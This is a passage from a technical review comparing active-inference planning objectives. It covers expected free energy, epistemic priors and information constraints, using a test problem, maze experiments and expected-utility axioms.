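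In this form the reference function is now fixed at p0 × p_des, as in the direct proposal, and the reward for information is a change to the functional. This makes the epistemic-priors proposal similar to generalised free energy, which is also ordinary free energy minus a reward for information. At t = 1 the two give identical results in the test problem.

The theorem also shows that the epistemic priors do not remove the benefit an agent gets from being undecided about its own later actions. In the earlier example, conditioning on success sent an agent to a room of ten mediocre buttons with probability 0.75, although the other room had a perfect button. The epistemic priors leave this probability unchanged. An agent that gives failure zero desired probability is certain of success whichever useful button it presses, so the entropies in the correction are all zero.

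Nuijten and colleagues therefore also add the planning correction, the uncertainty about each action given the state. Their progression is as follows.

| Objective | Entropies added to F(q\|\|p0 × p_des) at each step |
|---|---|
| Direct proposal | None |
| Planning with preferences only | H(A_t\|S_t) |
| Risk-minimising planning | H(A_t\|S_t) − H(S_{t+1}\|S_t, A_t) |
| Planning with expected free energy | H(A_t\|S_t) − H(S_{t+1}\|S_t, A_t) + 2H(X_{t+1}\|S_{t+1}, θ) − H(X_{t+1}\|S_{t+1}) |

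With the full correction, the agent always goes to the room with the perfect button. In the test problem, it always takes action 2, because the planning correction removes the softmax and action 2 has the lower cost.

To optimise this with message passing, the group introduces an adjustable distribution r for each conditional entropy, because H(Y|X) is the smallest possible average of −log r(Y|X), reached when r equals the agent's own conditional belief. Terms with a plus sign must be minimised over r, and those with a minus sign maximised. The solution is therefore a saddle point instead of a minimum, and the standard convergence guarantees for belief propagation do not apply. In practice, the researchers damp the updates and choose the amount of damping separately for each environment.

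#### Small changes to the entropies

In *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference*, Nuijten and Lukashchuk (2025) derived an earlier version of the theorem, whose correction has only one copy of H(X_{t+1}|S_{t+1}, θ) and no −H(X_{t+1}|S_{t+1}) term. The correction differs because they used the 2025 priors, in which e(s′) measured the uncertainty of the observation with θ unknown. That uncertainty includes everything the agent could learn about θ from the observation, so the ambiguity penalty and the novelty reward cancel. Nuijten and Lukashchuk noticed this and showed that a single prior could replace both factors.

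Suppose an agent with no preferences can look for an object or shut its eyes, and treats the object's location as an unknown parameter θ. Under the 2025 priors, looking has a novelty reward of log 2 and an equal ambiguity penalty, so the agent is indifferent. The 2026 priors measure ambiguity as if θ were known, so looking has no penalty and the agent looks with probability 2/3. The two papers describe the same three motives in almost the same words, but only the 2026 priors make the agent seek information about parameters.

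The 2026 theorem allows preferences over observations, but its correction still rewards the entropy of predicted *states*, so the objective does not become G_obs. This entropy is the information gain plus the uncertainty about the state that remains after the observation, and the agent is rewarded for both. If the object's location is part of the state, an agent with equal preferences over all observations is indifferent between looking and shutting its eyes, whereas the G_obs agent looks with probability 2/3.

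### Learning the model while planning

In these schemes θ is one of a finite list of known models. Waldeck (2026), in *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing*, extends the method to an agent that must learn the probabilities with which states produce observations and actions change states. The agent stores its beliefs as Dirichlet distributions, which amount to tables of counts. Each experience adds one count to an entry, and the expected probabilities are the counts divided by their total.

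The usual way to simplify this arithmetic is a mean-field approximation that treats parameters as independent of states and observations. Under that approximation, an imagined observation cannot change beliefs about the parameters, so q(θ|x′, s′) equals q(θ|s′) and their KL divergence is zero. This removes the novelty reward and, with it, the agent's reason to explore.

Waldeck's solution gives each step of an imagined future its own copy of the parameters, with a prior fixed at the agent's current belief. An imagined observation adds one count to its own copy and affects no other step. The agent can then calculate how much it would learn from each possible observation, and a fourth epistemic prior does the same for state transitions. However, novelty doesn't decrease within a plan, so a plan that visits the same unknown place twice earns the full reward twice. Replanning after every real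 step limits this problem.

Waldeck tested the method in two grid worlds. In the first, the agent had to learn how states produce observations. A short route led through fog, where observations were ambiguous, and a longer one let the agent identify every position. In the second, the agent had to learn the transitions, and could take either a route that worked half the time or an unmapped but safe detour. The table gives the average number of times each agent reached the goal.

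| Terms in the objective | Fog, 100 episodes | Detour, 300 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95.8 | 300 |
| Preferences and planning correction | 81.4 | 146 |
| Preferences only | 47.4 | 158 |
| All except novelty | 0 | 300 |
| All except novelty and the reward for unpredictable transitions | 0 | 146 |

The zeros in the fog maze are the most informative result. Without novelty, the agent still had its ambiguity penalty, but every unvisited cell looked maximally ambiguous and nothing rewarded finding out more. It therefore bumped into the wall beside the start in all 500 episodes across five runs. This shows that penalizing ambiguity can stop an agent from learning at all when it does not yet know how its sensors work.

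The detour is weaker evidence for the novelty term, because removing that term made no difference there. The reward for unpredictable transitions was enough to send the agent down the unmapped route, which happened to be both the least predictable and the safest. Waldeck acknowledges this coincidence and notes that the method's advantage depends on exploration being survivable, the unknown region being small and the knowledge being relevant to the choice of route.

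### Whether these are still priors

A prior ordinarily describes what an agent believes before it considers the evidence. But epistemic priors, like the earlier prior built from G, depend on the agent's beliefs about the unknowns, including the beliefs that the inference is supposed to produce.

Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge that the priors are "not chosen to encode intuitive a priori preferences" but constructed so that the free energy splits into expected G and complexity. They describe the optimisation as a fixed-point problem, in which the agent looks for beliefs that minimise a free energy whose priors depend on those same beliefs. They report that gradient methods converged reliably in their experiments, though in some runs of their largest environment the free energy rose during optimisation, which they attribute to the epistemic priors reshaping the policy.

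A more basic difficulty is that minimising this free energy no longer gives the same answer as applying Bayes' rule. At the minimum in the test problem, the agent believes that outcome 3 will follow action 2 with probability 0.634. If we calculate the epistemic priors from these beliefs and apply Bayes' rule with those priors held fixed, the probability is 0.75. The alternating scheme settles on beliefs that agree with Bayes' rule under the priors calculated from them, but those beliefs do not minimise the free energy. In ordinary variational inference the two methods give the same answer, which is why the minimisation is called inference.

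The construction also has the same weakness as the defence that G is a prior, because a modeller could add any other score the same way. For example, a factor of exp(−H_q(S′|a)) is as good a "prior" as e(a), but it produces an agent that avoids unpredictable futures. Nuijten and colleagues have shown that a variational free energy can contain expected free energy, which is useful for planning with message passing, but this does not imply that an agent that minimises variational free energy must seek information.

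### A minimum amount of information

Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, argues that a desired result of inference should not count as prior knowledge, and moves the reward for information from the model into a constraint.

The agent starts from p0 × p_des, with preferences over observations. Kouw first requires its beliefs about states, parameters and observations to equal the model's own predictions for each plan. Only the probabilities of the plans are then free, and the free energy reduces to

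KL( q(A) || p0(A) ) − average of log p_des(x′)

This is the restricted version of the direct proposal, which does not distort forecasts and gives action 1 a probability of 0.536 in the test problem. It has no interest in information, so Kouw adds a floor. The information that future observations give about states and parameters, averaged over the agent's plans, must be at least the entropy of p_des:

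Σ q(a) I(S′, θ; X′|a) ≥ H(p_des)

The standard method for such problems attaches a multiplier γ to the constraint, which gives

q(a) ∝ p0(a) exp( average of log p_des(x′) + γ I(S′, θ; X′|a) )

For longer plans, the exponent sums these terms over the time steps. At γ = 1 the formula is expected free energy with preferences over observations, and at γ = 0 the agent only pursues its preferences. Kouw's agent solves for γ. If the agent would gather enough information by pursuing its preferences alone, γ is zero. If it would not, but some plan supplies more than the floor, exactly one positive γ meets the floor. If no plan can supply enough, γ would grow without limit, so Kouw caps it at 1,000.

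We can produce all three cases in the test problem at t = 1 by varying p_des. Action 1 supplies no information, and action 2 supplies log 2, or 0.693.

| Desired probabilities of outcomes 1, 2 and 3 | Floor | Information if γ = 0 | γ | Probability of action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 | 0.394 | 0.561 | 0 | 0.809 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.394 | 0.036 | 4.57 | 0.569 |
| 1/3, 1/6, 1/2 (the original) | 1.011 | 0.322 | 1,000 (cap) | almost 1 |

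With the original preferences, no action can reach the floor, so the agent almost certainly takes action 2 and its preferences hardly matter any more. At t = 1/2, neither action supplies information, and the agent again takes action 1 with probability 0.536. With the cap at 1,000, however, it switches to action 2 once t is about 0.0085 away from 1/2.

In the middle row, the agent wants outcome 1 far more than any other and can get it for certain by taking action 1. But the floor makes action 2 more probable than action 1, and Kouw's agent always takes its most probable action, so it would give up the outcome it wants every time. Expected free energy would give action 2 a probability of only 0.1.

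Kouw includes the floor so that the agent makes its observations as informative as its preferences require. But the entropy of p_des measures how spread out the preferences are, and it is hard to see why vaguer preferences should require more knowledge. The floor is highest for an agent that wants nothing in particular. It also rises whenever the modeller adds something the agent can observe but does not care about, because indifference adds entropy.

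#### Kouw's experiments

In a T-maze whose correct arm gave a reward 98% of the time, Kouw's agent and an agent using expected free energy both visited the cue first in all 200 trials and then went to the rewarding arm. When Kouw fixed γ at 1 and gave both agents the same preferences, their plan probabilities agreed to within rounding error. A third agent, Q-MDP, which assumes that uncertainty will resolve without the agent having to seek information, reached the rewarding arm in 82% of trials.

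A harder task placed the cue at the end of a dead-end corridor, away from two possible goals. Kouw's agent visited the cue in every trial and reached the rewarding goal in 84% of them. The expected free energy agent never visited the cue and succeeded in 45%. Most of this difference came from p_des rather than the constraint, because p_des made losing no worse than having received nothing yet, so gambling was no worse than waiting. When Kouw made losses worse than waiting, the expected free energy agent visited the cue in every trial and failed in only one of 200.

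Kouw describes the weight on information, γ, as "solved rather than tuned", but in the corridor task it stayed at the cap of 1,000 that Kouw had set, because the agents' uniform preferences over everything except reward made the floor impossible to reach. When Kouw based the floor on the reward preferences alone and varied their entropy, γ passed through all three cases, and the agent went from gambling blindly to always visiting the cue.

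A last experiment shows how an excessive weight can hurt performance. In each trial, the agent had time either to visit a cue that revealed the rewarding goal or to test a gate whose destination it did not know. What it learned about the gate carried over to later trials. Kouw's agent tested the gate in each of the first 29 trials, picking the right goal only 34% of the time, then switched to the cue and picked correctly in every later trial. An expected free energy agent with a novelty term made the same switch after 15 trials and was right in 95.5% of trials overall, against 90.5% for Kouw's agent.

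## The proposals compared in simulation

The table lists each proposal's answer to the test problem when both actions have equal prior probability. The last column shows the probability that the agent, at t = 1, assigns to outcome 3 if it takes action 2. The true probability is 0.5.

| Proposal | Probability of action 1, t = 1 | Probability of action 1, t = 1/2 | Belief in outcome 3 after action 2 |
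|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey's rule | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.750 |
| One accurate model, no separate p_des | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| Divergence rule of 2013 | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.500 |
| Expected free energy | 0.366 | 0.536 | 0.500 |
| Direct proposal | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| Direct proposal, keeping the model's predictions | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.500 |
| Generalised free energy | 0.349 | 0.536 | 0.634 |
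| Free energy of the future, bias on observations only | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.500 |
| Free energy of the expected future, shared posterior | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.500 |
| Epistemic priors, not rescaled | 0.349 | 0.517 | 0.634 |
| Epistemic priors with the planning correction | 0 | 1 | 0.634 |
| Kouw's information constraint | almost 0 | 0.536 | 0.500 |

The rows for epistemic priors use preferences over states, as that proposal does.

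Many of these probabilities are close together. If the agents chose at random with the probabilities shown, an observer would need more than ten thousand choices from each to tell expected free energy from generalised free energy at t = 1. But simulated agents often take their most probable action every time, and then it matters only whether the probability of action 1 is above or below one half. An agent with a probability of 0.517 always takes action 1, and an agent with a probability of 0.366 always takes action 2.

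In the test problem, the agent makes only one decision and can't learn anything that would be useful later. Simulated mazes require a series of decisions and let the agent gather information for later ones. They also add approximations and optimisers, which can change an agent's behaviour regardless of how it combines its model with its desired outcomes.

### The grid worlds of 2020

Gottwald and Braun published two code notebooks with their article. One compares the formulations of active inference from 2013 to 2019, with mean-field and exact solutions for any number of time steps. The other uses a grid world to run the article's models, which include Jeffrey's rule, conditioning on success, ordinary expected utility, and the versions that reweight actions by a score Q. The article describes the results in words and doesn't give success rates.

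Conditioning on success let the agent settle on goals it could reach, which Jeffrey's rule did not. The expected-utility agent behaved much like the one that conditioned on success. These two methods also give similar results on the test problem, 0.536 against 0.5, because both weight each outcome by how likely the action is to produce it.

Mean-field beliefs can stop an agent from heading for its goal, as they did in these simulations. To see how, suppose an agent starts in cell 1 of a row and plans to move right twice. Each move works with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The exact forecast gives probabilities of 0.64 for cell 3, 0.32 for cell 2 and 0.04 for cell 1.

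A mean-field update instead averages the *logarithm* of the transition probability over the possible positions after the first move, then exponentiates and rescales. The agent cannot reach cell 3 from cell 1, so the average for cell 3 includes 0.2 × log 0, which is minus infinity, and cell 3 gets probability zero. Cell 1 also gets probability zero, because the agent cannot reach it from cell 2. The agent is now certain that it will end up in cell 2, and further updates do not change this. If its goal is cell 3, it sees no benefit in moving right twice. This failure comes entirely from the approximation, since an agent with exact beliefs and the same reference function would not have it.

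Gottwald and Braun found that accounting for the dependence of Q on the trial distribution q could greatly change an agent's behaviour in the grid world. It barely changes the action probabilities in the test problem. One possible reason for the difference is that wishful forecasts compound over many steps. If an agent expected to face the gamble of action 2 ten times in a row, raising its belief in the better outcome from 0.5 to 0.634 each time would raise the probability it gave to ten good results from about 0.001 to about 0.01.

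### A T-maze with a cue

In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten and colleagues compared three objectives on three tasks. The first is the direct proposal, with preferences over states. The second adds the planning correction to it, and the third adds the epistemic priors instead. All three agents used the same kind of optimiser, took the most probable action and replanned after every step.

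Where possible, the team also ran two methods from the pymdp library. The first, standard expected free energy planning, scores fixed sequences of actions. The second, Sophisticated Inference, a 2021 method from Friston and colleagues, searches a tree of possible futures and computes what the agent would believe after each possible observation.

| Agent | T-maze, success | Reactivity Maze, success | Reactivity Maze, visited cue | DoorKey, success |
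|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct proposal | 48% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| With planning correction | 52% | 17% | 0% | 89% |
| With epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Standard expected free energy | 100% | 61% | 66% | not run |
| Sophisticated Inference | 100% | 94% | 100% | not run |

The mazes had 200 episodes per agent and DoorKey had 100.

In this T-maze the agent can move only between neighbouring locations, so visiting the cue takes extra steps. The preferences, which apply to the final location, give the rewarding arm a desired probability of 0.649 and each of the other four locations 0.088. An agent that does not know which arm is rewarding therefore expects an average desired probability of 0.368 from ending in either one, and a detour past the cue does not change that average. The planning correction does not help, because it lets later actions depend on the agent's location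 but not on what the cue showed. The epistemic priors add a reward of up to log 2 for learning which arm is rewarding. Of the three agents, only the one with these priors visited the cue, and it did so in every episode.

The difference between 48% and 52% is not meaningful, because each of these two agents always went to one arm. They happened to pick opposite arms, which Nuijten and colleagues call a numerical artefact. In shorter tests of 20 episodes, the direct proposal scored 75% and the planning correction 25%. Nuijten and colleagues attribute the 25% to a lack of goal-directed priors, but their formulas give both agents the same preferences. The two rates again add up to 100%, so it is more likely that the agents again chose opposite arms and the reward was in the direct proposal's arm in 15 of the 20 episodes.

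The optimiser had a large effect on the agent with epistemic priors. The agent's free energy seemed to have converged after about 500 steps, but it needed about 1,500 to succeed every time. Over those steps, the probability that its first move would be towards the cue rose from about 0.05 to 0.41. An experimenter who stopped when the free energy flattened might have concluded that the epistemic priors did not make the agent curious. With 1,500 steps, only one of the tested learning rates let it succeed every time. The main experiment used 5,000 steps.

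### Plans, policies and the Reactivity Maze

The T-maze has no random transitions, so a fixed plan works as well as a policy once the agent knows where the reward is. Nuijten and colleagues designed the Reactivity Maze to distinguish between them.

The agent moves around a ring of five squares. The goal is one of two candidate squares, and a cue shows which. A knob with settings from 0 to 4 controls how reliable the agent's moves are. At 4 they always work, and at 0 every move drops the agent into a safe sink that it cannot leave. With the knob at 4, the agent gets a reward of 1 for ending on the goal and −1 for ending on any other square. It gets 0.33 for ending in the sink and −0.33 for ending outside the sink with the knob below 4.

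After visiting the cue, the agent returns to a random square. The move it needs next depends on where it lands, so a fixed plan that goes through the cue reaches a given square only one time in five. An agent that scores whole plans therefore undervalues the cue, even if its score rewards information.

The best evidence for this effect comes from comparing standard expected free energy planning with Sophisticated Inference. Both use expected free energy, but success rises from 61% to 94% when the agent can plan to react to what it observes. So a comparison between two merges can be misleading if one agent uses plans and the other uses policies. Replanning after each step hides part of the problem, because an agent that visits the cue can then use what it learned, but the agent still undervalues the visit when deciding whether to make it.

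Nuijten and colleagues say that the standard agent preferred the safe option in roughly a third of episodes. It skipped the cue in 34% of episodes but ended in the sink in only 21%. In another 18%, it reached neither the goal nor the sink, so a preference for safety does not explain all its failures.

The 100% success of the agent with epistemic priors has been attributed to a policy that can anticipate reacting to the cue. In this task, however, the agent's planned actions depend on its square and the knob, not on what the cue showed. It can anticipate reacting to where it lands, but the epistemic priors have to supply the value of reading the cue. Once the agent has seen the cue, it makes a new plan with the goal known.

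#### Summing over plans does not give a policy

Nuijten and colleagues also argue that an agent obtains a policy automatically by summing its joint beliefs over all future trajectories. On this view, a first action can get a high probability even if each plan that begins with it is likely to fail.

The earlier example with two rooms of buttons is a counterexample. Summing over trajectories sent the agent to the room of mediocre buttons three times out of four, and adding the epistemic priors did not change this.

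In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten and colleagues accept that such inference also needs the planning correction. The results from the Reactivity Maze fit this, since the direct proposal also let actions depend on the state there but never reached the goal.

#### Why the planning correction gambled

Under the direct proposal, the agent ended in the sink in every episode. With the planning correction, it ended there in 64% of episodes, reached the goal in 17% and failed in the rest. It earned an average reward of 0.18, less than the 0.33 it would have earned by always choosing the sink.

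The two merges can explain both results. Suppose the weight on each ending is exp(reward), and the agent has one move left with the knob at 4. The direct proposal models the agent's next move as random, so it gives the goal only a one-in-five chance. The average weight is 0.2 × exp(1) + 0.8 × exp(−1) = 0.838, well below the sink's exp(0.33) = 1.391.

With the planning correction, the agent assumes that it will move to one of the two candidate squares. Each is the goal with probability one half, so the gamble's average weight is ½ exp(1) + ½ exp(−1) = 1.543. The gamble now looks better than the sink, although its true average reward is zero. The correction stops the agent from treating its own choices as luck, but the agent can still be optimistic about which square is the goal. The experiment may have scaled the weights differently, and in the paper's other tests this agent's success rate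 ranged up to 40%. The gamble and the sink may therefore have been nearly tied, so that the optimiser often decided between them.

### DoorKey and the limits of one ablation

DoorKey is a standard reinforcement-learning task in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the next room. Nuijten and colleagues made it harder by reducing the agent's view from 7×7 cells to 3×3. The agent planned 20 steps ahead and could take at most 35. The two pymdp methods could not run because they need a complete list of states and observations, which would be too large here.

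The direct proposal succeeded in 4% of episodes, while the planning correction and the epistemic priors each reached 89%. The correction was enough to solve the task but not necessary, since the paper's own formulas show that the agent with epistemic priors does not have it. The paper nonetheless concludes that the correction is necessary for planning over many steps in this environment.

We would expect the direct proposal's low score, because its agent treats its later moves as random, and random moves rarely pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal in that order. Why the epistemic priors helped so much is less clear, because they do not remove this fault. The reward for learning where the key and door are may have brought the agent close enough to use them. The agent with the epistemic priors was slower than the one with the planning correction, averaging 30.7 steps against 27.3.

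The success rates could not show whether the priors add anything *to* the planning correction, because no agent in this experiment had both.

The choice of optimiser affected the results on this task too. Each agent ran 3,000 optimisation steps before every move, or up to 105,000 in an episode. When Adafactor replaced the usual optimiser, Adam, the epistemic agent failed to converge in some conditions. The agent using the direct proposal converged equally well with both.

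### Adding the terms one at a time

In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten and colleagues tested agents with both the planning correction and the epistemic terms. They ran five methods for 1,000 episodes each in three grid worlds. In each world, the agent did not know the layout but had a short list of possible layouts.

| Terms in the objective | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
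|---|---|---|---|
| Direct proposal | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Planning correction | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Planning correction and reward for unpredictable transitions | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Alternating epistemic priors, without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| Planning correction and all epistemic terms | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a 4×4 grid with two hidden holes, and one move in ten slips in a wrong direction. It gets a reading for every cell, with more noise for cells further away. A scan takes one step and makes all later readings almost perfectly accurate. This lowers the ambiguity of every state that follows, so an ambiguity penalty is enough to make the scan worthwhile. Both agents with that penalty learned to scan and succeeded about 96% of the time, with or without a novelty term.

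RockSample, the rock-checking task mentioned earlier, removes this shortcut. A check gives one reading of one rock and leaves later observations as noisy as before, so it adds value to the objective only through what it shows about the rock. The reward is 2 for collecting a good rock, −3 for collecting a bad one, and 1 for leaving. The four agents without a novelty term left immediately, while the fifth collected 98.7% of the good rocks. On average, half of the three rocks are good, so an agent that collected every good one and no bad ones would average 1.5 × 2 + 1 = 4. The fifth agent averaged 4.01, which is about as good as possible.

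In Wumpus World the agent looks for gold on a 5×5 grid with four pits and a monster. A breeze means a pit is nearby but does not show which cell it is in, and the agent is also unsure of its own position. A scan sharpens the readings for only one step. The agent with all the terms again did best, though it reached the gold in fewer than half its episodes.

Nuijten and colleagues argue that the agent with a reward for unpredictable transitions reached 24% because random slips give that reward something to act on. But only one move in a hundred slips in Wumpus World, compared with one in ten in Frozen Lake, where the same reward brought no benefit. Poor convergence may be part of the explanation, since this method converged in at most 40% of runs at any setting in separate tests on Wumpus World. In the two episodes that the paper illustrates, the direct proposal and the planning correction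 stall near the start, while this agent wanders across the grid. Wandering sometimes finds gold, so part of the 24% may come from unstable beliefs.

The comparison with the alternating method has a similar problem, because that method differs from the best agent in two ways. It recalculates the epistemic priors between rounds of inference instead of optimising everything together, and it leaves out the novelty term. The paper concludes that accounting for novelty requires joint optimisation, but the missing term alone could explain the method's failures in RockSample and Wumpus World. Testing an alternating method with a novelty term would separate the two explanations.

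Neither paper covers all four combinations of the planning correction and the epistemic priors on the same task, which would be the simplest comparison. The first paper includes no agent with both. The second includes an agent with both and one with the correction alone, but none with the epistemic priors alone.

### What small tasks can establish

Small tasks help show what an objective leaves out. In RockSample the five agents have the same model and preferences, and Nuijten and colleagues calculate every factor of the model exactly. If four agents never check a rock, we can trace the reason to their objectives or planning methods rather than to a badly learned model. One such task is enough to refute the claim that an agent using the direct proposal with this kind of planner always looks for useful information.

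A planner that could make later choices depend on future readings would check the rocks even without a separate reward for information. The experiments include no such planner, so they do not show how a novelty term compares with better planning.

The tasks also make information unusually valuable and safe to obtain. The designers provide a cue or scan that works and a list of layouts that always includes the true one. An agent that had to learn what its sensor readings mean could behave very differently, as happened in Waldeck's fog maze. The designers also choose p_des, and in Kouw's corridor task, changing how undesirable a loss was had a larger effect than switching between the two objectives.

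Agents that all score perfectly also can't be ranked by score. Three methods reached 100% in the T-maze, and in Kouw's version the constrained agent and the expected free energy agent both visited the cue every time. The test problem separates some of these proposals because it offers a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, and because changing t changes how the gamble is described but not its results. None of the mazes varies the description this way.

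The published results also measure success and reward, not the accuracy of the agents' forecasts. Yet the last column of the opening table shows that agents with almost the same action probabilities can hold very different beliefs about what will happen. A maze experiment could test the forecasts by comparing how often each agent expected to succeed with how often it did.

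## Whether any principle singles out one proposal

The proposals disagree much less when each action has a certain outcome. Suppose three actions have equal prior probabilities and each guarantees a different one of the test problem's outcomes. Almost every proposal with a separate p_des then gives the actions probabilities of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, the same as p_des, because a certain outcome has no entropy, the agent learns nothing from it, and wishful beliefs cannot change it. Under the planning correction, however, the agent always takes the action that guarantees outcome 3. An agent that always takes its most probable action would also choose that one under any of these proposals. A principle for choosing between them therefore has to concern how an agent should value an uncertain outcome.

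### The axioms of expected utility

The standard answer is expected utility theory, which assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and ranks options by their average utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if an agent's preferences satisfy a few axioms, they have this form for some utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four axioms. Three of them are that the agent can compare any two options (completeness), that it prefers A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C (transitivity), and that an option ranked between two others is exactly as good as some gamble between them (continuity).

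The relevant axiom is the fourth, independence. If an agent prefers A to B, it must also prefer a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C, provided C has the same probability in both. The gambles differ only if C does not come up, in which case the first gives the agent A, which it prefers to B.

In a single decision, both versions rank actions by expected utility. The direct proposal uses p_des as the utility, and the version that keeps the model's predictions uses log p_des. Both therefore satisfy independence, although the second breaks continuity if some outcome has a desired probability of zero, because that outcome's utility is then minus infinity. The axioms allow any utility function, so they do not favour either version.

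The divergence rule violates independence. An agent that follows it prefers outcome 3 to outcome 2. If C is also outcome 3, independence requires the agent to prefer a guaranteed outcome 3 to a coin toss between outcomes 2 and 3. But the agent prefers the toss, as it did when a third action guaranteed outcome 3, because the entropy of a gamble is not the average of the entropies of its parts.

Expected free energy over observations also breaks the axiom, for every value of t. Suppose a device tosses a coin and takes action 1 on heads and action 2 on tails. Using the device gives a G of 0.131 at t = 1 and 0.477 at t = 1/2. Both are lower than the G of either action, so the agent prefers using the device to choosing either action directly. At t = 1/2 the whole advantage comes from learning how the coin landed.

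Jeffrey's rule does not provide a fixed ranking to test. It makes action 2 twice as probable as action 1 in the original problem, but makes the two actions equally probable once the agent has a third action that guarantees outcome 3.

### Can matching be defended?

One argument for the axioms, which Schwarz summarises in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, is that an agent that violates them is disposed to make a series of choices that is certain to leave it worse off. Suppose an agent that follows the divergence rule already has outcome 3 for certain. It will pay a small fee to exchange this for the coin toss. If the toss gives outcome 2, it will pay again to exchange that for outcome 3. It ends up with outcome 3 again, minus one or two fees. An agent that foresaw the second trade could avoid the loss by refusing the first.

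Some people seem to have good reasons for preferring a coin toss to either of its results. *Fairness, risk preferences and independence* describes a well-known example in which a parent has one indivisible good for two children and would rather toss a coin than give it to either. Segal's *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections* lists replies from the economist John Harsanyi, including that one child still ends up with everything and that the parent does not have to follow the coin. A parent who cares about fairness presumably would follow it, because losing a fair toss is different from being passed over. But if these are different outcomes, we can give them different utilities, and the parent's preference no longer violates independence. The divergence rule can't be defended this way, because outcome 2 is no better when it results from a toss.

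The divergence rule is also hard to defend by reading p_des as a range to stay within, as in homeostasis, rather than as a ranking. Suppose three levels of blood sugar are equally acceptable, and p_des gives each a probability of 1/3. Holding blood sugar steady at one level has a divergence of log 3, or 1.099, while letting it vary at random among the three has a divergence of zero. The rule therefore favours making blood sugar fluctuate. An animal that accepts the whole range should be indifferent between the two, as it would be under either version of expected utility.

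Gottwald and Braun suggest that a spread-out p_des may describe a satisficing decision-maker, one who settles for anything good enough. The same difficulty applies, since someone who would accept any of three outcomes does not need a mixture of them. Matching suits an agent that needs a mixture, but a utility function over whole sequences of outcomes can also describe that need.

#### An irrelevant coin

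Matching also depends on how much of the world the modeller counts as part of the outcome. The divergence rule differs from expected log-preference only in its entropy term, so the two rank actions the same if the outcomes of every action have the same entropy. In the LessWrong post *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, johnswentworth (2021) points out that adding variables can always make the entropies equal.

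Suppose a coin decides whether action 2 gives outcome 2 or outcome 3. Someone tosses it whichever action the agent takes, and the modeller adds the result to the description of the outcome. The agent does not care how the coin lands, so the desired probability of each original outcome divides equally between heads and tails. Both actions now have an entropy of log 2. The divergence for action 1 is still 1.099, but for action 2 it rises from 0.549 to 1.242. These divergences equal the figures that expected log-preference gave before the coin result was added, and the probability of action 1 rises from 0.366 to 0.536.

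The irrelevant detail that split outcome 1 in two earlier did not affect the divergence, but this coin does, because it determines the outcome of action 2. The agent's preference between the two actions has reversed because the modeller recorded a coin that the agent does not care about. This seems a worse problem for matching than the violation of independence, which a defender of matching could accept.

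### An argument for the logarithm

If we give up matching, we still have to choose between p_des and log p_des as the utility. Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A conversion between utility and information*, offer a principle that would settle the choice. They require rewards to be real numbers, to add up, and to rank events in the same order as their probabilities. Rewards add up if, for example, the reward of coffee and a croissant equals the reward of coffee plus the reward of a croissant given that one has coffee. They prove that the reward must then be k log p, where k is any positive constant.

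These requirements are hard to accept as an account of preference because they apply to events as well as to single outcomes. In the test problem, the event "outcome 1 or outcome 2" has a desired probability of 1/2, so its reward is higher than that of outcome 1 alone, even though outcome 2 is the one the agent wants least. Under expected utility, the event's value would lie between the values of the two outcomes.

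Additivity is more convincing for complete outcomes made up of separate parts. For example, a farmer's p_des might treat two years' harvests as independent and give a large harvest probability 0.9 and a small one 0.1 in each year. With log p_des as the utility, a large harvest in the second year is worth log 9 more than a small one, whatever happened in the first. With p_des as the utility, it is worth 0.72 more after a large first harvest but only 0.08 more after a small one. If the farmer cares about each harvest separately, the logarithm is the better choice. This depends on the farmer's preferences, however, and a different agent might need both harvests to succeed.

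### Sharpening the preferences

Ortega and Braun's constant k is arbitrary, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number does not change how an agent ranks gambles. When log p_des is the utility, this multiplication raises p_des to a power β and rescales it, which sharpens the distribution if β is above 1. The table gives the probability of action 1 in the test problem at t = 1, to show whether the proposals come to agree as β grows.

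| Proposal | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct proposal, keeping the model's predictions | 0.536 | 0.672 | 0.808 | 0.947 |
| Divergence rule and expected free energy | 0.366 | 0.507 | 0.678 | 0.899 |
| Direct proposal | 0.500 | 0.208 | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| Generalised free energy | 0.349 | 0.189 | 0.033 | 0.001 |
| Jeffrey's rule | 0.333 | 0.116 | 0.017 | below 0.001 |

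When β passes about 4.8, the divergence rule switches to action 1 and from then on ranks the two actions as expected log-preference does. This happens because action 1's advantage in expected log-preference is 0.144β, which grows with β, while action 2's advantage in entropy stays at log 2.

The direct proposal moves the other way, towards the action with the best possible outcome, as it did when λ increased. Under Jeffrey's rule, the agent nearly always draws outcome 3 as its goal, and only action 2 can achieve it. Generalised free energy also favours action 2, because the agent increasingly believes that this action will produce outcome 3.

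As β grows, the proposals therefore converge on two answers. In the first two rows, the agents' forecasts stay accurate, and the agents come to prefer the action with the better average log-preference. In the other three, the forecasts become more wishful, and the agents come to prefer the action with the better best case. Sharpening makes matching agree with one kind of maximising, but doesn't settle whether an agent should count on good luck.

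Sharpening p_des also changes the agent's preferences. At β = 5, where the divergence rule has only just switched, the sharpened distribution already gives outcome 3 a probability of 0.88. If p_des is meant to describe a range of acceptable outcomes, sharpening it this much loses that range unless all the outcomes in it are equally desirable.

### When expected free energy maximises reward

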